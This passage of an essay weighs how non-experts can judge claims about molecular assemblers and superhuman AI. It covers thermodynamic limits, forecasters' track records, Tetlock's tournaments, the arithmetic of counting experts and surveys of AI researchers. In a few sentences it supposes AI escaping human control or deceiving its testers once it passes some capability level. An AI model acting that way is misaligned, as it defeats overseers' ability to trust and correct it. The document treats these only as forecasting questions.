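Experimenters have demonstrated some of the parts. In 2003 a group at Osaka University used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. In 2008 a British research council funded Moriarty to test reactions that Freitas and Merkle had calculated. His group reported in 2011 that it could flip pairs of silicon atoms between two positions by pressing on them with a tip. These results refute the claim that machines can never do chemistry by positioning. But they involve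 one or a few atoms at a time, on carefully prepared surfaces, and are very far from a factory. When GiveWell (2014), a charity evaluator, interviewed Moriarty about nanotechnology as a possible global catastrophic risk, researchers were still working on both microscope tips and self-assembling molecules.

The most developed form of atom-scale manufacturing today is used for quantum computing. A microscope tip removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a coated silicon surface, and a gas containing phosphorus then reacts only at the bare spots. In 2012 a group at the University of New South Wales used this method to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom, and by 2025 researchers were building small quantum processors with it. The tip controls where the reaction happens, as Drexler said a machine could, but the rest of the chemistry depends on the gas and the surface, and the method works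 for very few materials.

As of autumn 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler. Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They based this on the 45 years that passed between the first hand-operated self-copying device, a set of wooden blocks, and the first automatic one, which was made of Lego. They added 45 years to the dates in the 1970s when biologists first reassembled a living amoeba from parts of others. A single interval between two unrelated devices was poor evidence, though they did say that progress would depend heavily on funding. Smalley's remark about scientists who say that something is possible has so far held up better than his claim that assemblers are impossible.

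The absence of an assembler does not prove Smalley's claim that one can never be built. Freitas and Merkle are correct that one working design would establish possibility, while establishing impossibility requires an argument that covers every design. Smalley tried to give such an argument, but it failed because ribosomes do what he said no machine could do. Its failure does not prove that an assembler is possible.

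Someone who now wants a judgement on assemblers could reasonably look for a writer who says which parts of the question they know. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on whether an AI could use nanotechnology to kill everyone, opens with such a statement. The writer, a computational physicist who simulates things at this scale, disclaims specific expertise in the topics covered and thanks Moriarty for answering questions about the experiments. This lets readers distinguish the writer's own knowledge from Moriarty's.

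### Whether superhuman AI permits such calculations

Physicists can make some calculations about superhuman AI that resemble Drexler's, including one that uses the same quantity, kT. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived a lower limit on the heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. The limit is kT times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer operating at this limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on 20 watts, which is roughly the power a human brain uses.

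By rough estimates, the brain's cells send each other about 10¹⁵ signals per second or fewer. Even if a computer had to erase a thousand bits to imitate each signal, the limit would allow it to run thousands of times faster than a brain. Existing computers use far more energy per bit than the limit requires, just as existing tools cannot make Drexler's arm. But the laws of thermodynamics do not seem to prevent a machine from thinking much faster than people do.

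The calculation assumes that thinking depends on these signals and that a computer can imitate them well enough. Someone who rejects either assumption will not accept the conclusion. The human brain at least shows that matter can support human-level intelligence, much as the ribosome shows that matter can assemble molecules. Neither example shows how much better a manufactured version could be.

Even a sound argument of this kind would show only that superhuman AI is possible, not how it would behave. The formula for heat has no term for goals, just as the formula for the arm has no term for which atoms are at the tip.

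Showing that something is possible also takes a different kind of evidence from predicting its behaviour. Drexler could pick whichever assembler was easiest to analyse, because a single workable design would prove his point. Someone predicting how superhuman AI will behave cannot pick the design, because the prediction has to hold for the system that companies build, and they will choose it for its usefulness and cost. They will probably also train it, as they train current models, without specifying every part. A design for a dangerous system and a design for a safe one would show that both are possible, but a listener would still not know which to expect.

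Safety margins are also harder to apply to AI. An engineer who worries about jitter can make the arm stiffer and calculate how many errors that prevents. Researchers can try to make an AI system's goals more reliable and test whether current models then misbehave less often. But nobody has a formula that connects such an improvement to the chance that a much more capable system will misbehave.

Some limits hold however intelligent a system is. A one-time pad is a secret random key that is as long as the message it encrypts and is never reused. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that text encrypted this way is equally compatible with every possible message of that length, so even a superhuman AI could not read the message from the encrypted text alone. This is a firm prediction about a machine that does not exist. The proof covers only a system without access to the key,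 and it does not help us judge whether a superhuman AI would try to steal the key or would succeed.

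## Track records

When nobody can calculate how a machine will behave, a listener can still ask how often each speaker has been right before. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence a layperson has. A layperson who judges two experts by their arguments has to understand those arguments, and one who judges them by their degrees or by how many colleagues agree with them has to rely on other experts, who may be no more reliable. But anyone can check a prediction once the predicted date arrives, as in Goldman's example of an eclipse.

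A track record is useful only if its claims are specific enough for both sides to agree on what would count as a failure. The claims also need dates, because no one can say when a prediction that AI will "soon" stall has failed. Events must already have shown whether the claims were right. Finally, the listener needs a fair sample, ideally everything the person predicted on the subject over some period, rather than a list of successes chosen by the forecaster or of failures chosen by a rival.

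Two experts' track records are easier to compare if they answered the same questions. A forecaster who says every January that no country will leave the United Nations that year will probably have a perfect record, but it will show no skill, because anyone could have matched it by assuming that things would stay the same.

### How little a short record proves

Suppose a listener wonders whether a forecaster is skilled, meaning that she gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, or is only guessing and gets half of them right. So far she has answered seven out of ten correctly. Each correct answer is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, times as probable if she is skilled as if she is guessing. Each wrong answer is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, times as probable. For all ten answers together, the ratio is:

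1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3

So the record favours skill over guessing by odds of only about 2.3 to 1. A listener who started out thinking that one pundit in ten has this much skill should now put the chance that she does at about 20 per cent. The same rate of success means much more over a longer run:

| Record | Odds in favour of skill | Chance of skill, starting from 1 in 10 | Chance that a guesser does at least this well |
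|---|---|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 14 out of 20 | 5.2 to 1 | 37% | 6% |
| 28 out of 40 | 27 to 1 | 75% | 0.8% |

Very few people who argue about superhuman AI have made forty predictions whose outcomes are now known. The table also makes most of their records look more informative than they are, because it assumes that the questions are independent. Someone who correctly predicted that each of the next seven language models would beat the one before has made closer to one independent prediction than seven.

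The calculation also assumes that the listener chose the forecaster before looking at the record. If a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right. A journalist looking for someone who "saw it coming" will find that person, and will have to wait for the next ten answers to learn whether they have any skill.

Many forecasters give probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. Psychologists often grade these with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

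Forecasts of extinction are nearly impossible to score in this way. If one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2030 at 20 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, human survival into 2031 favours the second person by 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. The sceptic will feel vindicated, but a listener will have learned less about the two forecasters than from three more correct answers to ordinary questions.

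### Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky said publicly that AI with goals its makers did not intend was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (not the reporter who criticised Drexler), argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this more than to any other smart person who has thought about the risk for a long time. Garfinkel thought the danger deserved extremely serious attention, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He worried that newcomers were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to a few famous people.

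Garfinkel's clearest example is about molecular nanotechnology. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", a few years before the date he attributed to Drexler. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and hoped that superhuman AI would come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this reasoning was a substantial part of the case for founding Yudkowsky's institute. In 2001 Yudkowsky also expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

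Both predictions were specific and dated, and both were wrong. The nanotechnology prediction, though, has been shown wrong only about its date. Nobody can check whether the technology would destroy the world, because nobody has built it.

Garfinkel calls his other examples more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite itself and set off an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, both of which have turned out to be central to the AI that companies built. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. The debate therefore counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that Hanson was a reliable forecaster.

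Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky treated weak arguments as nearly decisive. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent when, in Garfinkel's view, the case for it still had large gaps. That may be a fair criticism, but it is not part of a track record in Goldman's sense, because a reader has to judge the arguments to know whether Yudkowsky overrated them, and novices consult track records to avoid having to do that.

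Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to use an example from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty. He kept it because the belief was so similar to Yudkowsky's later one about AI, and because he does not think twenty is all that young. Yudkowsky has disavowed what he wrote before 2003, but according to Garfinkel he has explained mainly why he was slow to see the danger of AI, not why his forecasts were overconfident. Even so, a forecast made 23 years before Garfinkel wrote is weak evidence about anyone's present judgement.

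The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked them and that a full survey would surely give a more positive impression. He defended this by saying that Yudkowsky already has very respectful readers and often draws attention to his own successes. That is a good reason to tell readers about the failures, but adding hand-picked failures to the successes Yudkowsky chose to highlight does not produce a fair sample.

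Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to the post, thought that even an honest count would mislead. Someone who opens up a subject has to make large claims, some of which will be wrong, while people who come later can repeat the ones that have held up. He called a mixed record "the price of entry", and said that those with cleaner records mostly had them because they had made no big claims. He also pointed out that the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is a good reason to credit Yudkowsky with originality, but it doesn't show that events have proved him right.

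In an exchange with Paul Christiano, another researcher who worries about AI, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. The result favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. This is slightly weaker evidence than seven correct forecasts out of ten would be that a forecaster is skilled rather than guessing.

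Ngo and Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about how to respond. Ngo wanted to correct for the overconfidence but still give Yudkowsky's view a good deal of weight. In his example, a donor is deciding whether to fund Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the ideas behind it, and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. If the donor halves Yudkowsky's confidence and gives it 30 per cent of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 per cent. That is only twice what the donor would get by ignoring him, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes such a decision.

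Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that other decisions are far more sensitive to the probability that AI kills everyone. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one case out of 10,000 if that probability is 99.99 per cent, but in more than half of cases if it is below 50 per cent. A funder choosing between AI and pandemics therefore needs to know whether Yudkowsky's probability estimates are reliable, as well as whether his ideas are interesting.

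These replies do not refute Garfinkel's conclusion, because it is a limited one. Anyone who wants the public to trust Yudkowsky's probabilities more than his colleagues' needs to show that his forecasts have been unusually accurate, and the Olympiad forecast is not enough. Garfinkel did not show that Yudkowsky forecasts worse than his colleagues, because he did not compile their failures.

### Pinker's record, and Alexander's

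In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, with money staked on the audience's vote. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, saying that such debates "select for zingers and gotchas". He also asked whether bets shouldn't be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". This is a good standard. Alexander answered with a letter that went through Pinker's own past statements, citing doubts from three different years:

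- 2019: around the time of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Pinker began predicting that AI would not become more intelligent than it already was. This is Alexander's summary.
- 2022: language models were failing questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander argued that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not.
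- 2023: Pinker pointed out that the AI of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

The 2022 example is the strongest, because the two men expected different answers to the same question. GPT-4 came out the following year and, as Alexander says, added two and one without trouble.

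The 2023 example is weaker than Alexander makes it sound. Pinker told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that for 25 years he had begun his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI lacked common sense. That year, he said, he was "terrified" that his examples would be obsolete, so he already thought a program might pass his test. He then asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it replied that this "was not specified". His remark about exponential improvement was a forecast, but he did not say what he expected to improve or by when. A system can also improve a lot every year without improving exponentially.

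Other things Pinker wrote at the time contain no forecast. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in 2023, he accused people who fear AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". No new AI model could show whether that accusation is right.

Still, Alexander is right about the general direction, and Pinker does not deny it. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter.

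How much this should lower his standing depends partly on how independent the three doubts were. Suppose a believer in scaling, the view that larger models trained on more data will keep getting more capable, gave each new generation an 80 per cent chance of clearly beating the last, and a doubter gave it 40 per cent. One success would favour the believer by 2 to 1, and three independent successes by 8 to 1. But companies built these generations by much the same method, so the right ratio is probably between those two.

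How much Pinker's track record matters also depends on which of his arguments is being judged. One is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, so nobody can extrapolate a single quantity called intelligence from animals to humans to machines. Pinker defended this view in the 2022 dispute, and it seems to have led him to expect too little of the next models, so it deserves less trust than it did. Another is that people who predict doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and a model's ability to count trophies is not evidence against this.

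Alexander's own record needs the same scrutiny. He was right about GPT-4 in 2022, but he chose that example himself. The best-known forecast he worked on, *AI 2027*, dates from April 2025 and is still unresolved. Pinker mocked it because 2027 was only weeks away, but a forecast for 2027 could not yet have failed in November 2026. A quiet 2027 would also be consistent with the forecasters' later median dates. Allowing for those dates is fair, because the forecasters really were uncertain, but it means the public will have to wait years before *AI 2027* can count for much in anyone's record.

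Alexander has also put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker notes that he gave no dates. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in Rand's voice, awards Pinker a point for calling such figures "moods with decimal points". The insult is partly deserved, since nobody can score an undated probability of extinction. But the figure at least shows how worried Alexander is, and Pinker has no better track record to support the much lower risk he assumes.

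### What scored forecasts show about groups

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by collecting forecasts in advance. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 people who made their living commenting on politics and economics. Over about two decades they gave probabilities for more than 80,000 possible outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock scored every forecast, so the results did not depend on which ones people chose to remember.

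The experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving each outcome an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own subjects than well-read outsiders. The experts journalists consulted most often tended to be less accurate than the rest. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who tried to explain everything with one big idea.

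Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 he helped run a team of thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. He called the most accurate 2 per cent superforecasters, and most of them did well again the next year, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. But most of the questions closed within about a year, and in his earlier study experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance on forecasts five years ahead. Superforecasters have therefore demonstrated a skill that laypeople can check, but only on questions much nearer than 2100.

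The philosopher Moti Mizrahi used findings like Tetlock's in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion Are Weak Arguments* (2013). He reasoned that an expert's opinion is a good reason to believe a claim only if experts are right considerably more often than chance. Studies found that they often do little better than chance and worse than simple rules, so he concluded that arguments from expert opinion are weak.

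Another philosopher, Markus Seidel, objected that Mizrahi was himself relying on experts, the psychologists who did the studies. Mizrahi can answer that he relies on their data rather than their say-so. A better objection is that the studies do not cover most of what people ask experts. Researchers who study forecasting choose questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and they do not test whether chemists know the boiling point of ethanol. Mizrahi's evidence is therefore a poor reason to distrust a chemist on that question. It is a good reason to distrust a political scientist on when the next coup will happen, and most questions about superhuman AI are more like that one.

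Tetlock and his colleagues also tried to apply the method to human extinction. In the summer and autumn of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some in AI and others in risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The participants discussed their forecasts for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but this barely narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. At the end, the typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the typical AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

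The participants had also answered questions about the near future, which the institute scored in 2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but both underestimated progress in AI. On questions about mathematics and language benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent. Superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent.

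The experts therefore have the better record on AI, although not a good one. The results are also dated, because the participants estimated the risk of extinction before they had seen any of the AI systems that people argue about today.

The institute has since begun regularly surveying experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In another report that year, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was again substantially underestimating progress.

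When a group's forecasts keep missing in the same direction, a listener can adjust for it. Readers of the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores should probably expect faster progress than the median forecast. How far to move the 2050 date is less clear, because the definition is demanding and AI might take years to master the last few occupations after it has passed every written test.

### From benchmarks to superhuman AI

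It takes several steps of inference to get from a good record of forecasting benchmarks to the conclusion that a forecaster deserves trust about superhuman AI. People with such records often claim that trust, or let others claim it for them.

Decent evidence supports the claim that benchmark scores reflect some general ability. Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. Someone who can forecast one benchmark can therefore probably forecast others. Predicting that this ability will keep growing until AI systems outperform the best humans at nearly everything requires a further assumption. Past scores are relevant to that too, though Alexander agrees that the improvement will eventually level off. But judging whether such a system would be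 dangerous or safe requires knowing what goals it would have and whether people could control it. Skill at forecasting test scores has no obvious connection with either question.

In the 2022 tournament, the institute found little relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions it could score and how likely they thought extinction was. People who feared AI and people who did not did about equally well, so their records gave a listener no reason to prefer either side.

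A smaller study by the institute shows why this may not change soon. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) covered 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, nobody will be able to tell from those years which group is right.

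In the Olympiad forecasts, for example, the result favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano on the pace of progress in mathematics. But both think that AI may escape human control. They differ mainly on how likely that is, and a gold medal in mathematics provides almost no evidence about it.

Predictions about what AI will be able to do sometimes bear on whether it is dangerous. If someone argues that AI can never be dangerous because it will never write working programs, that argument fails once AI writes programs that work. A prediction that models above a certain level of ability will start to deceive their testers can also be tested, if the level is given in advance. Forecasts of how AI will misbehave are much more relevant to whether AI is dangerous than forecasts of test scores, and a long, dated list of them would be the most useful record anyone could now compile.

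### Clarke's first law

People who expect superhuman AI or molecular assemblers often point to eminent scientists who wrongly called something impossible. Arthur C. Clarke turned this observation into a rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). According to Clarke's first law, when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Smalley stated nearly the same rule, and Drexler quoted it against him.

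Clarke had good stories of experts wrongly dismissing future technologies. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that known materials and forces could not produce a practical flying machine. In 1956, the year before Sputnik, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called talk of space travel "utter bilge". Rutherford's remark about moonshine is similar, as is the remark by Admiral Leahy that Drexler's supporters like to quote.

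Anthologies of eminent scientists wrongly calling things impossible leave out the cases where the scientists were right, so they cannot show how often scientists are wrong. Suppose eminent scientists have called 1,000 things impossible and been right about 950. Someone who collects only their mistakes will find 50, enough for a chapter. If the scientists had been wrong 500 times, the author would choose the 50 best stories, and the chapter would look much the same.

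Scientists who correctly call something impossible tend not to get credit for it, because no single event proves them right in the way that the first flying machine proved Newcomb wrong. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. No such machine has worked in the 250 years since, but hardly anyone counts the Academy's judgement in favour of distinguished scientists.

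Retelling also makes the errors look worse when it leaves out qualifications that made the original judgements defensible. Woolley's complaint was partly about money. He doubted that anyone would pay for space travel and thought the funds would be better spent on telescopes. Newcomb, like Rutherford, was talking about means that were already known.

Clarke's law also does not cover the mistake of being too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He may still count as right under Clarke's law, because he said that something was possible and the law ignores dates. People who doubt today's forecasts of superhuman AI quote Simon as often as their opponents quote Rutherford, and the failed promises they collect are no more representative than Clarke's examples.

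## Counting experts

A listener who cannot find a useful track record may instead count the experts who endorse a claim. Surveys, open letters and joint papers all encourage this, because a claim seems more credible with more endorsements. A second expert's agreement sometimes does make a claim more credible, but it can also add nothing.

### When a second opinion adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions. But someone who already knows what the guru thinks learns nothing more about the subject by polling his followers. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people does not make it more credible if all four heard it from the same neighbour.

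Goldman shows why with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each asserting it. The chance that both assert it is the chance that X does, multiplied by the chance that Y does once X has. The ratio for both experts together therefore splits into two parts (the vertical bar means "given"):

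P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

When experts X and Y both endorse a claim, the strength of their combined evidence is the product of two ratios. The first is X's own likelihood ratio. The second is Y's chance of agreeing with X if the claim is true, divided by Y's chance of agreeing with X if it is false. A blind follower is certain to agree either way, so the second ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that figure is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

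Suppose a listener gives the claim a 10 per cent chance, which means odds of 1 to 9, and each expert is three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false:

| Who asserts the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| One expert and a blind follower | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| One expert and a partly independent one | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
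| Two independent experts | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent experts | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

For example, the partly independent expert might agree with the first expert 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 60 per cent when it is false.

For expert Y to count separately from expert X, the two need conditional independence, which means that Y could have noticed an error that X made. They can have this even if they have talked to each other. Y might have run a separate experiment, or might have listened to X's reasons, thought of objections that X had never considered, and found that the objections failed.

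A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose a leader and 99 blind followers assert the claim, while two independent experts deny it. Each of the two is three times as likely to deny the claim if it is false as if it is true. The hundred people multiply the odds by 3 and the two experts divide them by 9, so the probability falls from 10 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Goldman's example is evolution. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not want a layperson to side with the creationists for that reason, because he assumes that they depend more on their leaders.

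The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two experts in the same field often owe their views to the same third person. If Goertzel was right that Bostrom's core ideas came from Yudkowsky, many of those who fear superhuman AI owe their views to one man. People who dismiss the danger may also share a source, such as a teacher who thought the subject was silly.

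Experts can lack independence without copying anyone. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines that Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, and the others all say it is male. A bystander who knows all this should think the two answers about equally likely, because after hearing one of the others, the bystander could have predicted what the rest would say. Barnett concludes that agreement adds nothing when a listener could have predicted it with certainty. A thousand researchers who extend the same graph of AI progress are in a similar position, unless some of them have checked the graph.

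### Good judges of forecasters

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman goes too far and gives a qualified defence of counting experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecaster. Sensible people in her city believe whatever she forecasts because they know how often she has been right. They contribute no meteorological evidence of their own, but people who forecast badly can still be good judges of forecasters, so their trust is a reason to believe her.

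The objection is sound. Suppose the listener is unsure whether an expert is genuine. A genuine expert would assert the claim 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A fraud would assert it half the time either way. If the listener puts the chance that she is genuine at 62.5 per cent, her assertion has a likelihood ratio of 3, as before. The listener then learns that she has a follower, who had a 90 per cent chance of following her if she is genuine and a 50 per cent chance if she is a fraud. This raises the chance that she is genuine to 75 per cent and the likelihood ratio of her assertion to 4. The probability of the claim is now 31 per cent instead of 25.

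Goldman's formula gives the same answer. As far as the listener knows, the follower has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with the expert if the claim is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, because an expert who asserts something true is more likely to be genuine. The formula still holds, but Goldman was wrong to assume that a person who copies an expert never adds evidence.

The gain in this example is small, and it grows with the number of followers only if they have judged the expert independently. A researcher who believes Hinton about extinction after watching his judgements on neural networks hold up for years provides some evidence of his reliability. But if ten thousand people believe him because he won a Nobel Prize, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the prize itself.

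Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them, so their choices no longer reveal what they themselves know. Opinion about AI may have moved partly this way in 2023. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* recalls that in January the magazine's editors expected to struggle to convince outsiders that the danger was serious. Within months, Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, the *Financial Times* had published an essay about catastrophe, and Britain's prime minister had called AI an existential risk. New AI models presumably changed some minds, while other people were reacting to Hinton, and counting worried people can't separate the two groups.

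### Whom to ask, and what

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter said it would never happen. Etzioni considered 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

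Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone in his survey about a threat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered it saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be either bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity.

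Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's question, and that alone defeats his headline. But their own evidence was weak, because only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied to Bostrom, and an outcome can be bad on balance without coming close to extinction. According to FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed and where Dafoe was a research associate, their detailed comparison showed that the two surveys had similar results. Etzioni and his critics drew opposite headlines from much the same opinions.

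Anyone who reports what "experts" think has chosen which groups to count, and different groups give different answers. Etzioni and Bostrom both asked eminent AI researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and Field found that safety researchers were far more worried than other academics.

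*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the opinions of 272 people. They included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030. Here a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are not as much worse than the tournament's as they sound. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. This lets participants correct mistakes, but it makes their final answers less independent than their first ones.

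Even with a clear definition, people may answer different questions. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, says the poll defined superintelligence as a system far better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6 per cent of respondents thought such a system already existed.

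### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, works there. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them took part, about 15 per cent of those contacted.

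The researchers asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave an even chance for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116, 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. The people who answered about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem further off. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A smaller change of wording had a large effect too. The combined estimate of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task was 17 years away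 when participants named the year themselves, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for years that the researchers had chosen.

The answers about extinction were also inconsistent. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this, which is only one of the ways it could happen. An outcome must be at least as likely as any one of the ways it could happen, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to the risk.

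Grace and colleagues acknowledge such problems. They describe the participants as experts in AI who, as far as anyone knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting, and they treat the results as one kind of evidence among several.

Alexander cited the group's next survey, of 1,580 researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the group collected the answers in December 2024 but published the survey in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people, and about 10 per cent replied. The even-chance date had moved to 2042 for every task and to 2098 for every occupation, still 56 years apart. The median answer to the broad question about extinction had doubled to 10 per cent.

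A narrow majority, 51 per cent across three versions of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from about 5 to 95 per cent, though those extremes are very unlikely. In 2023 the researchers found that most of the groups they compared had replied at similar rates, but they could not compare the opinions of people who never answered. They also think their latest sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The results are therefore weakest on the views of people who work with the newest systems.

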